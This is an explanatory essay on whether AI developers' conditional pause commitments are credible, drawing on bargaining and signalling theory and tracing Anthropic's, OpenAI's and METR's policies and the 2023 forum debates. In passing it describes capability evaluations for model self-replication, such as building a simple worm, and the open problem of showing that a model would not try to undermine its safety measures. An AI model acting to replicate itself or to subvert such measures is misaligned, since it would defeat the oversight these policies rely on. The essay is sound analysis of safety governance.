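# Conditional pause commitments by AI developers: their function and credibility

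## What a conditional pause commitment is and what would make one believable

A conditional pause commitment is a developer's public promise to stop or delay the training or release of AI models if a stated condition arises. Since 2023, several AI companies have put such promises in writing, usually in a frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026.

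In a simple conditional pause commitment, a company might promise that if tests show its model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, and its protections against misuse and theft are not ready, it will stop training stronger models until those protections are ready. This is a type of "if-then commitment", the broader term for a promise that ties a capability to required safeguards. The company has to pause only if its model reaches the dangerous capability before the safeguards are ready.

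A few technical terms recur in these policies. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Pretraining is the first stage of building one, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Reinforcement learning is a later stage, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, which in this context usually means what harm it could help someone do.

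### The parts of the promise

The trigger is the condition that brings the pause into force. Usually, it is met when a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards, and the company does not yet have those safeguards. Someone has to measure both, and the results can be inconclusive. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer make a good case that the risk from a model is low and cannot yet persuade others that it is high. Karnofsky helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, develop the idea of these policies in 2023. He later led the drafting of the version in which Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so he is well informed but also an interested party.

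A vague trigger weakens the promise because it makes it easier to deny that the trigger has been met. The economist Thomas Schelling described the same problem with threats in *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956). If someone threatens to punish behaviour beyond a certain limit without defining the limit carefully, both sides would rather avoid the punishment when the moment comes, and the vagueness lets them agree that nobody has crossed the line. A developer near a threshold is in much the same position, and so are the customers and investors who would lose by a pause.

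The promise also has to specify what stops. A company that halts only pretraining can still sell its existing models and make them more capable through reinforcement learning. If it halts only releases, its staff can still use the unreleased model, perhaps to build the next one, and the weights could still be stolen. Two companies can therefore both promise "a pause" while committing to very different sacrifices.

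The commitment also needs a condition for ending the pause. The natural condition is that the missing safeguards are complete, but a policy could instead require an outside reviewer's approval, or let the company resume once a rival has overtaken it. The commitment's credibility depends heavily on who decides whether the condition has been met. A chief executive who runs the business and also judges whether the safeguards are sufficient has more discretion than one who needs the board's consent. Schelling argued similarly that in a negotiation, an agent whose instructions are visibly hard to change is more believable than a principal who can concede on the spot.

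The last part is the power to change the text. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise its policy, but he also reports that he began pushing for the 2026 revision a year before it appeared, which suggests that revising took effort. A policy may also contain an escape clause, which lets the developer set the promise aside, usually when competitors do not follow similar rules. In 2023, METR proposed a clause that would let a developer continue if it believed its rivals' continued progress posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its own work was no longer safe. METR was concerned that cautious developers might otherwise slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. That concern is serious, but in Schelling's analysis, any loophole the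 other party can see makes a commitment less credible.

### What the promise can be for

A conditional pause commitment can serve purposes other than bringing about a pause. Karnofsky lists three goals from 2023: to press companies to finish their safeguards in time, to try out practices that regulators could later require of everyone, and to build agreement about which AI capabilities are dangerous and what would reduce the danger. He writes that a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal".

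He wrote this in defence of a revision that removed the promise, and people tend to remember their own intentions favourably. But the METR escape clause dates from 2023 and fits his account, since it shows that the designers did not want a careful company to stop while others continued. The clause does not establish what the companies led other people to expect.

A conditional pause commitment creates pressure inside the company. Once leadership has publicly declared that a model with a certain ability needs a certain protection, falling short becomes embarrassing, and staff who need help from other departments can point to the declaration. Karnofsky argues that the commitment doesn't have to be ironclad for this to work. The target does have to be achievable, because a goal that nobody knows how to meet gives staff little to organise around and managers a reason to hope that the trigger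 stays far away.

Regulators who doubt that the company would keep its promise can still use the promise as a template, by copying the thresholds and safeguards into law and enforcing them themselves. But they will hesitate to do so if they conclude that the company does not intend to adopt the safeguards it describes. The promise can also serve the third goal, agreement about risk, despite considerable doubt that the company would keep it, provided the company publishes its evaluations and reports them honestly.

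A promise can also win trust. A researcher who worries about AI may prefer to work for a developer that has promised to pause, a business customer may see a more responsible supplier, and an official may see less need for a strict law. The company gains this trust as soon as people believe the promise, possibly years before any trigger. If they are wrong to believe it, the company has gained their trust on a false basis, even if the document was useful internally. The remaining function, actually stopping, depends only on whether the company would carry out the pause when it became expensive.

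### Cheap talk, costly signals and time inconsistency

Economists call communication "cheap talk" when the words themselves do not change anyone's payoff. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use the example of a job applicant, Sally, to show when such talk is informative. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but the employer, Rayco, initially thinks each is equally likely. Rayco wants her in a demanding job if her ability is high and in an undemanding job if it is low. Suppose that Sally wants the same. She gains 2 from the demanding job if her ability is high, 1 from the undemanding job if it is low, and nothing from a job that doesn't match her ability. She then has no reason to lie, so Rayco can believe her.

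Farrell and Rabin then change one number so that the demanding job pays better and a low-ability Sally would also gain 2 from it. Sally now claims high ability whether or not she has it, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the general result that no message carries information in equilibrium when the speaker always wants the listener to take the same action.

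A company that wants outsiders to trust it, regardless of what it will do later, resembles the Sally who always wants the better-paid job. But Farrell and Rabin show that cheap talk keeps some meaning when the speaker's interests partly match the listener's, and the leaders of an AI company may fear the same catastrophe that the public fears. If they do, outsiders can learn something from their statements, though less than if the company had no revenue at stake.

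The standard remedy is a costly signal. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that carry a political, reputational or monetary cost for the sender if it fails to follow through. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a state to send one. Leaders can tie their hands, by arranging to suffer later if they back down, or sink costs, by spending money at the outset, as when they mobilise troops. Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, explains that either can work because a resolved actor sends a signal that an unresolved one would find too costly, so observers can tell them apart. Quek adds two mechanisms, costs that the sender incurs in instalments and costs that it can recover over time, and CSET applies all four to AI.

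A written pause promise ties a company's hands because the company would be penalized for breaking it, even though it gives up little by publishing it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how large such a penalty must be for states that might gain overwhelming power from AI. If the penalty is smaller than the gain from breaking the promise, an actor with bad intentions can imitate restraint, wait for the opportunity and then renege. They add that intentions can change, because leaders leave or change their minds. Their subject is governments facing the risk of war, but a company can also replace its chief executive, and its revenue can outgrow penalties that looked heavy when it made the promise.

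Schelling illustrates a binding commitment with a house sale. A buyer values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay only $16,000. Telling the seller this achieves little, because the seller knows he would pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays above $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, and he can prove this by showing the seller the contract. Schelling notes that the seller might still find the third party and pay for the buyer's release. A company that can rewrite its own policy has a weaker commitment still, because it can release itself. Only its reputation holds it to the policy, and Schelling notes that a pledge of reputation works only if outsiders can see both the pledge and the outcome.

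Even an honest promise runs into a further problem, known as time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977) gave the classic account in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They call a policy consistent if, in every period, it is the best choice given what has already happened and given that later choices will be made the same way. They showed that choosing the best action at each moment can produce a worse outcome than following a rule.

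Patents are one of their examples. The prospect of a patent encourages people to invent. Once an invention exists, society would do better to let everyone use it freely, so a government that decides afresh at that point would refuse the patent. Inventors who foresee this do not invent. The mathematics for two periods is short. Let S be the objective, π₂ the policy in period 2, and x₁ and x₂ the public's decisions in the two periods, which depend on policy through the functions X₁ and X₂. The best plan for π₂ satisfies

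∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0.

The last product captures how expectations of policy in period 2 affect behaviour in period 1. A government that waits until period 2 to choose its policy drops this term, because behaviour in period 1 can no longer change.

For a pause promise, x₁ is the trust that recruits, customers and officials extend now, and π₂ is the later decision to pause or continue. When the trigger fires, the company already has that trust and would only lose by pausing. Kydland and Prescott stress that this problem does not come from short-sightedness. It does not require lying either, since a company may fully intend to pause when it makes the promise and still find, when the trigger fires, that every argument its managers consider favours continuing. The main counterweight is future trust, because a company that expects to need people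 to believe it again has something to lose by breaking its promise.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Two developers, Alder and Birch, would each gain 10 from making a pause promise and lose 100 from carrying out the pause. They differ only in how much they would lose by breaking the promise: 30 for Alder and 150 for Birch, which depends more heavily on its reputation. The chance that the trigger fires is p.

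| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of pausing | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of breaking the promise | 30 | 150 |
| Choice if the trigger fires | breaks the promise | pauses |
| Expected result of promising | 10 − 30p | 10 − 100p |
| Makes the promise if | p is below 1/3 | p is below 1/10 |

Alder would break its promise, since losing 30 is better than losing 100. It still makes the promise whenever p is below 1/3, because the gain of 10 then exceeds the expected penalty. Birch would keep its promise, so it promises only when p is below 1/10.

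If both companies think the trigger unlikely, say at p = 0.05, both promise. An observer who began with even odds on whether a given company was an Alder or a Birch still has even odds after reading the promise. If p is between 1/10 and 1/3, only Alder promises, because Birch takes its word seriously and stays silent. A promise is then evidence that the company would break it. What an observer can learn from a promise therefore depends heavily on how likely the companies thought the trigger was.

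Now suppose the companies can withdraw early, at a loss of 15. They have already received the gain of 10, so it no longer affects the choice. Alder compares a certain loss of 15 with an expected loss of 30p and withdraws once p passes 1/2. If Birch would also lose 15 by withdrawing, it compares that with an expected loss of 100p and withdraws once p passes 0.15. Birch withdraws at a lower p because it would have honoured the promise, so staying exposes it to the larger loss from a real pause.

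An easy exit also changes the original decision to make the promise. Suppose each company can always see the trigger coming in time to withdraw. The most either can then lose is 15, and each makes the promise whenever p is below 2/3. Alder and Birch no longer differ, because neither ever has to choose between keeping its word and breaking it. Birch would have to lose at least 100 by withdrawing for the promise to hold it however likely the trigger becomes. The power to change the text therefore deserves as much attention as the trigger.

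So far both companies count only their own gains and losses. A third developer, Cedar, has Alder's numbers but also counts the harm that a pause would avert, which it values at 80. Its net loss from pausing is 20, less than the 30 it would lose by breaking the promise, so it would pause. Suppose Cedar later concludes that its rivals would simply continue and that a lone pause would avert nothing. It would then no longer have the 80 to count and would be in Alder's position. If it comes to think a lone pause would be harmful, it has a reason to withdraw at once, without waiting for p to rise. Karnofsky argues along these lines that some competitors would treat a lone pause as an opportunity, and that the company that paused might look alarmist and lose influence over policy. He also grants that a lone pause could be right in some future circumstances. His judgement about the circumstances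 is open to dispute, but someone could hold it sincerely, so withdrawal alone doesn't prove bad faith.

### Observations that would separate the readings

Both the promise and the withdrawal can be read in more than one way, so the useful evidence is conduct that would make little sense for a company that never meant to pause. Spending on preparation is the most direct evidence, but the kind of spending matters. Spending on stronger filters or better protection of weights makes a pause less likely to be triggered, because the safeguards will be ready when the threshold is reached. That is good, and it shows that the promise is pushing the company to prepare, but a company that never intended to pause might do the same.

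Preparing for the pause itself is stronger evidence that a company would keep its commitment. A company could keep enough cash to survive a delayed launch, write contracts that permit one, and plan what its training staff would do in the meantime. It could also make their pay depend less on rapid growth, since employees who would lose money in a pause may oppose it or leave for a rival. These measures cost money now and are useful mainly if a pause happens, so they are sunk costs in Fearon's sense. They also change the company's incentives. If preparation cut the cost of Alder's pause from 100 to 25, Alder would keep its promise even if its character and reputation stayed the same.

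Outside verification addresses the trigger. A company that judges its own evaluations can keep p low by interpreting ambiguous results in its own favor, and outsiders would see only that no trigger had fired. This is harder if a reviewer can see the underlying results and is free to publish a disagreement. Such a reviewer is not easy to find. Karnofsky notes that many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could be major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. He also expects government agencies to be reluctant to comment publicly on a single company. An external reviewer that depends on the company's goodwill provides weaker verification than an independent one.

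A company's behavior is most revealing as a model approaches the threshold. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to conclude that its systems lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not believe the company made unreasonable calls. Observers can check whether a company raises thresholds or loosens definitions as its models get closer to them, and whether it ever publishes a finding that hurts its own interests. A delay that the company had no commercial reason to make is better evidence that it will keep its commitment than any restatement of its principles.

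Small delays are easier to find than large ones. Schelling recommended dividing a big commitment into small steps, so that each party can test the other's good faith while risking little, and both come to value the trust they have built. A developer that holds back a release for a few weeks over a minor shortfall gives some evidence of good faith, but only for pauses that would lose it no more than that one did. Alder, which would lose 30 by breaking its word, would keep a promise to pause if pausing lost it 20 but break it if pausing lost it 100.

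## 2018 to 2023: the first written promises to stop

OpenAI first promised to stop in 2018, five years before any company had a frontier safety framework. In its Charter, a statement of principles, it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said it worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race, with no time for adequate precautions.

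The trigger was therefore a rival's progress, whereas in the promises of 2023 it was the danger of the developer's own model. OpenAI suggested that a typical condition might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and left the specifics to case-by-case agreements. It named nobody to judge whether the condition had been met, so OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival had the right values, took safety seriously and was likely to succeed soon. These are all matters of opinion, and a company that did not want to stop could claim that its rival fell short on any of them without openly breaking its word.

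The clause does not mention training or release. Ceasing to compete would presumably end OpenAI's own attempt to build AGI, but OpenAI might still sell its existing products or train models for the project it was helping. The Charter has no amendment procedure or list of exceptions, but the clause's conditions are so open to interpretation that OpenAI hardly needed either. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, so stepping aside would have meant giving up something it considered essential to its mission.

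In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in early 2023, OpenAI still cited the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI's new principles of April 2026 leave out the promise to step aside, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. But OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026, with the clause intact, so it is unclear whether the company considers itself bound by it.

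### From an immediate pause to a conditional one

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The request did not depend on any test of what the next models could do, so someone who doubted that a model slightly stronger than GPT-4 would be dangerous had little reason to support it.

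Some people who took the risks seriously wanted a pause conditional on evidence of danger. One of them, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, complained in *RSPs are pauses done right* that pause advocacy lacked a coherent policy position, and recommended responsible scaling policies (RSPs) as a necessary first step. Their central idea, which he called "evaluation-gated scaling", is that a laboratory may build more capable models only if a set of evaluations shows that doing so is appropriate.

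Hubinger took his definition from ARC Evals, the group that later became METR. The group set out the idea in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which it published on 26 September, a week after Anthropic had adopted a policy in the same spirit. A good policy, in its view, had five components:

- **Limits:** the observations about dangerous capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe.
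- **Protections:** the measures needed to contain the risks.
- **Evaluation:** procedures for catching early warning signs.
- **Response:** readiness to pause if capabilities pass the limits and protections cannot catch up quickly.
- **Accountability:** ways for outsiders to check compliance, and safeguards against rushed or opaque changes to the policy.

METR illustrated this with a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. If the developer could not prevent users from obtaining this help, it would have to refrain from deploying the model, even internally. If it could not prevent theft of the weights, it would have to secure them as well as possible and avoid developing further models with such capabilities until its security was good enough.

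For more extreme capabilities, METR suggested that a policy might commit the developer to pause indefinitely. Its example was a model that could cause human extinction, or that could automate AI research and so quickly lead to such a model. Adequate protection might then require major advances in the basic science of AI safety, which could take a long and unpredictable time. This was a much larger commitment than the six-month pause in the open letter, although it would take effect only if the capability appeared.

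METR hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry. If the evaluations were accurate enough, development would halt where dangerous capabilities appeared and otherwise continue. This is an advantage because people can agree on a test without agreeing on its likely result. But it also makes a company's promise to pause harder to interpret because, as with Alder and Birch, a developer that considers the danger remote gives up little by making it. METR wrote only that adopting a policy should "ideally" be a strong and reliable signal of how a developer would behave.

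When first published, *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies* presented these policies as one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of a major catastrophe. Some readers worried that this made them sound like a substitute for regulation, or for an immediate pause if the world could achieve one reliably. In October 2023, ARC Evals (now METR) changed the passage to compare the policies with "business as usual" and added that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

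### The escape clause and its duty of candour

METR attached demanding conditions to the escape clause it proposed for developers facing unacceptable risks from their rivals' progress. Before using the clause, a developer would have to advocate intensively for regulation. Afterwards, it would have to keep testing for dangerous capabilities and keep working with governments on immediate limits for all developers, including itself.

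The developer would also have to admit explicitly to its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the clause, that the catastrophic risks were immediate, and that its own systems were among the sources of those risks.

These duties would have discouraged developers from using the exit clause. A company that told a government that its own product posed an immediate catastrophic risk would invite regulation and might lose staff. This gives a developer a reason to finish its safeguards early, so that it never has to make the admission. However, the developer alone would decide whether the conditions for using the clause had arisen, and METR's clause did not require it to tell the public. METR also had no power over developers, so each company could decide whether to adopt the clause and its duties.

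### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 1.0

Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Anthropic (2023) put version 1.0 into effect on 19 September and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. The policy covered catastrophic risks, which Anthropic defined as damage on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it.

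The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely following the biosafety levels that the US government uses for dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 was for models that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models that showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but did not yet pose a significant risk, and Anthropic placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at this level. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic did not define ASL-4, but promised to do so before training an ASL-3 model.

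Anthropic set a numerical trigger for self-replication. It would give the model tasks that a human expert could complete in roughly two to eight hours, such as building a simple computer worm that spreads to unprotected machines. The model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and would meet the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic described its five sample tasks as placeholders that would almost certainly change substantially. It set no numerical trigger for misuse. It would compare the model's help with what people could already get from search engines and textbooks, and it acknowledged disagreements even about which threats to consider.

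The policy set separate conditions for training and release. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would need security strong enough that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights and states could not steal them without significant expense. It would also need to limit access to its training methods and define both ASL-4 and tests for its warning signs. ASL-4 had not yet been defined, and this condition was the easiest for outsiders to check because they could see whether Anthropic had published a definition.

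The policy set further requirements for release, which also applied when Anthropic's own staff used the model. World-class experts would have to fail to extract seriously dangerous help after spending at least many dozens of hours on each subject. Anthropic would also have to run automated systems to detect misuse and keep records of the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. The policy forbade both training and release when the measures required for each were missing.

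#### How the evaluations were meant to stop training in time

A model could cross a threshold between two tests during training, so Anthropic built in a margin. It measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power a model of a given ability would have required without improvements in training methods. It promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from other sources. It aimed to set the tests to trigger while the model was still a factor of six below the level that worried the company.

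Suppose the warning signs first appear at an effective compute of 100 and the dangerous level is 600. Anthropic tests the model at 99 and finds nothing. The next test, at 396, finds the warning signs. Training has gone well past the point where they first appeared, but effective compute would still have to grow by a factor of about 1.5 to reach the dangerous level. The method works only if the margin between the two levels is about sixfold. Anthropic could not be sure of that, because nobody could reliably establish the upper limit of a model's abilities.

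If a test triggered and the next level's security measures were already in place, Anthropic would activate them and carry on training. If they were not, it would pause training and analyse the risk. What happened next depended on the result of the analysis:

- If Anthropic concluded that the test had been too cautious and that the model was not close to the next level, it could write new tests, update the policy and resume.
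- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and implemented its security measures.
- If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and its senior managers would consider whether to delete them.

Under the policy, if Anthropic found that it had made a mistake about a model already on sale, it would also stop supplying that model to new customers and check existing uses for a safety emergency.

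The first of the three outcomes would let Anthropic end a pause without needing an exception. Tests can be too cautious, and a company that could never correct them would sometimes stop for no good reason. But Anthropic would be deciding whether the tests of its own model were too cautious while a pause was costing it money.

#### Was it an explicit promise to pause?

When announcing the policy, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if scaling outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures. It repeated the point in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its submission to the UK government. The word "implicitly" could suggest that readers inferred a promise Anthropic never quite made.

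Anthropic wrote in its 2023 policy that following the scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling" of its models, hold back their release, or both, if it could not comply with the required procedures. In its list of initial commitments, it promised more directly to "pause training before a model's capability level outstrips" its security measures. A reader in 2023 had good reason to believe that Anthropic had promised to pause, and that its competitors' behaviour would not ordinarily excuse it from doing so.

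Anthropic also thought the condition could be met in practice. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two, and saw a real risk that the next generation of models could qualify as ASL-3. This does not establish whether Anthropic expected to fall short of the requirements, and people soon made forecasts about whether it would. The ASL-4 requirements looked harder to meet. An early sketch included security beyond that of the strongest technology companies and an "affirmative case" that the model would not try to undermine its safety measures. Anthropic did not know how to make such a case.

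The policy committed Anthropic to prepare for a pause: "We will manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training". The same clause covered a long delay between training and release. During a pause, Anthropic would work on the missing measures while its partners kept access to models that had already passed their evaluations. In *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit Trust*, a forum copy of the announcement, the company also assured customers that the policy would not disrupt the availability of its products. Anthropic would therefore have fallen behind in developing better models during a pause, but kept most of its existing revenue.

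This clause is the closest the document comes to the costly preparation that would distinguish a company that meant to pause. But Anthropic did not specify a cash reserve or promise to report publicly on its preparations, so outsiders could not tell whether it was keeping this commitment. The main check was an internal quarterly report to the board, in which a Responsible Scaling Officer would describe how well Anthropic was implementing the policy and would have to note any deficiencies.

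Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the policy at the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023 and stressed the pressure it created inside the company. In Anthropic's *UK AI Safety Summit*, he said staff should expect missed safety deadlines to affect whether the company could continue training and ship products on time. He said the security and testing teams, among others, had greatly increased their hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. This is evidence that the promise had some effect on the company, although the hiring was meant to make a pause unnecessary.

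#### How Anthropic could leave the promise

Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of outsiders with a role in the company's governance, but it did not need the Trust's consent. Anthropic had to publish a change before acting on it, but set no waiting period. It expected most changes to be incremental, such as new safety levels or different tests, but the board could use the same procedure to remove the promise to pause.

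Anthropic also made an exception for an "extreme emergency", which was narrower than METR's escape clause. Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it. If AI would help in the defence, Anthropic could envisage substantially loosening its restrictions. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. An ordinary commercial rival that trained models without adequate safeguards would not fit this description.

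Under version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic measured a model's danger against what people could do without it, so a model might later need fewer safeguards if society's defences improved. In a footnote, Anthropic excluded the effect of other companies' language models from this comparison, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Without changing the policy, it could not argue that its own model added little risk because a competitor had already released something equally dangerous.

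### OpenAI's separate limits on release and development

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. It covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy, with the risk in each area rated Low, Medium, High or Critical. OpenAI would rate each model before and after adding safeguards, which it called mitigations, and the second rating would determine what the company could do with the model.

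| Risk after mitigations | Can OpenAI develop the model further? | Can OpenAI release it? |
|---|---|---|
| Low or Medium | Yes | Yes |
| High | Yes | No |
| Critical | Only to improve safety | No |

OpenAI's framework restricted both release and training, but training only at the highest risk level. A model would rate High, for example, if it gave someone who had taken an introductory undergraduate biology course enough help to create a biological threat. OpenAI could not release that model until mitigations reduced the risk to Medium, but could continue making it more capable. Supplying the model only to trusted customers might count as such a mitigation, so OpenAI would not necessarily have to keep it in-house.

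OpenAI also promised to strengthen its security against theft by the time any model reached High risk before mitigations. Unlike Anthropic at ASL-3, it did not commit to halting training if the work was late. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed the framework in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* but thought the Critical thresholds were too high. The objection matters most for training, since too high a threshold would let a company keep training a model after it should have stopped.

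Forecasts could trigger the limits early. In one of OpenAI's hypothetical scenarios, staff find a better way to prompt a model and project that its successor will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. The company agrees to stop training the successor until mitigations can keep the risk at High or below. It then develops the mitigations, its tests show that they are sufficient, and an outside auditor confirms this. OpenAI thus illustrated the pause with a case in which it was able to build the missing safeguards.

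OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group would aim to recommend measures as targeted and undisruptive as safety allowed. OpenAI called pausing "the last resort (but potentially necessary) option". The chief executive, or someone he designated, would make the final decision and could do so without the group. The board could reverse the decision. Independent auditors would check the evaluations, but the group would schedule the audits unless the company's leadership or board requested one.

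The beta framework had no exception for competitors. OpenAI could release itself from the promise by changing the framework through the same process it used for other decisions. Staff would submit new wording with the evidence for and against it, the chief executive would decide, and the board could overrule him. OpenAI required a record that the board and employees could see, but not a public notice or an admission of danger like the one METR had proposed. Mowshowitz observed that the framework relied on OpenAI honouring its spirit. This was especially true of the thresholds, because the chief executive could approve raising one as a model approached it.

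## 2023 and 2024: the dispute over whether the triggers would ever fire

A developer that has made a conditional pause commitment will pause only if one of its models reaches the threshold, the required safeguards are late, and the company keeps its word. In autumn 2023, when Anthropic's policy was a few weeks old and OpenAI's had not yet appeared, supporters and critics disagreed about whether each of these would happen, often without saying which one they meant. Two people could agree that Anthropic would never pause even though one expected it to finish the safeguards early and the other expected it to find an excuse.

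Much of the argument took place on two online forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, whose contributors include AI safety researchers and some employees of the companies involved.

### Would a model reach the threshold?

Supporters and critics came closest to agreeing on this forecast. Anthropic had written that the ASL-3 requirements might become relevant within a year or two. Karnofsky wrote in October 2023 that he saw a serious risk, above 10%, that AI that could transform the world would arrive within a few years. In April 2025, traders in *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3*, a market on the play-money forecasting site Manifold, gave a 72% chance of such an announcement by the end of that year.

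The dispute was more about whether Anthropic's tests would detect the danger in time. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Paul Christiano (2023) put the chance that the company's ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%". Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which housed ARC Evals, and had advised Anthropic on its tests. He was also one of the first members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so he knew the policy well but was not an outsider.

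In *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic's plan to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute would work only if abilities grew smoothly. The plan also assumed that other people would not find much better ways of using a model than Anthropic's own testers had. If either assumption failed, a model could pass the threshold without the tests detecting it.

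Another critic, Simeon Campos, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that the thresholds measured the wrong thing. Campos had been working on AI standards and studying safety rules in dangerous industries, especially nuclear power. Nuclear regulators start from an acceptable level of risk, such as one serious accident in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and work back to the measures needed to achieve it. The new policies instead started from a capability, such as helping most people with a life sciences degree to make a biological weapon. Campos asked whether it would be fine if the model could help only 10% of them, which nobody could answer without a stated level of acceptable risk.

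Campos had also asked some forecasters and safety researchers he knew how likely an ASL-3 system was to cause human extinction in a given year. He reported answers several times above 1%, and up to 5%. This informal poll of acquaintances is weak evidence about the actual risk. But if the answers were even roughly right, Anthropic could follow its policy exactly, never trigger a pause, and still run a risk that few people outside the company would accept.

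### Would the safeguards be late?

Christiano wrote that a good policy would set out specific conditions for a pause, "even though the goal is to avoid ever ending up in that situation". If staff know that a missed security deadline will halt training, they hire and build early enough to have the safeguards ready when the model reaches the threshold, and training continues. On this view, a well-designed trigger should rarely fire, and years without a pause would suggest that the policy was working. At the UK summit, Amodei had described the same pressure on Anthropic's staff.

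The argument depends on staff believing that the company would stop. If they expect management to waive the deadline, they have less reason to hurry. Christiano accordingly claimed that Anthropic's policy both created urgency about the safeguards and made a pause more likely if they could not be ready in time, though he did not say how likely a pause was.

Critics replied that a company can also avoid a pause by setting itself an easy standard. The dispute was sharpest in the replies to *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), a post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards any technical progress towards smarter-than-human AI as unacceptably dangerous at present. The post, published on 31 October, reviewed the safety policies that companies had submitted for the summit. Soares welcomed that companies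 had begun to name conditions for pausing, but he wanted them not to build more capable systems unless they had a strong reason to. He thought even the most conscientious companies were scaling by default and giving vague conditions for stopping. He gave every company an F, though some got "a much higher F grade than others".

In the comments on *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, one critic argued that Anthropic's security requirements were a list of tasks it could simply carry out. If a company promises to do something fairly easy before it scales further, the critic wrote, saying that it has specified when it would pause might be technically accurate but is misleading, because readers will think the commitment is stronger than it is. A defender replied, "By design, RSPs are conditional pauses; you pause until you have met the standard", and said the policy was supposed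 to encourage companies to meet the standard early.

The defender and the critic agreed that Anthropic had promised to improve security and define ASL-4 before scaling further, but only the defender thought "concrete commitments" was a fair name for these promises.

Evan Hubinger had a similar exchange with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Hubinger argued that the security conditions alone could trigger a pause, but Habryka could not see how. He agreed that the security measures were expensive, but said he would call something a pause only if Anthropic wanted to continue and could not. He compared the policy to OpenAI's promise to spend a large share of its computing power on alignment research while it trained its next model, which nobody would call a commitment to pause.

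Hubinger conceded that people knew in principle how to build the required security, so Anthropic could always end a pause with enough time and effort. He also accepted that the commitment to pause scaling was relatively weak. But the order still mattered, because Anthropic had to have the security in place before it had an ASL-3 model.

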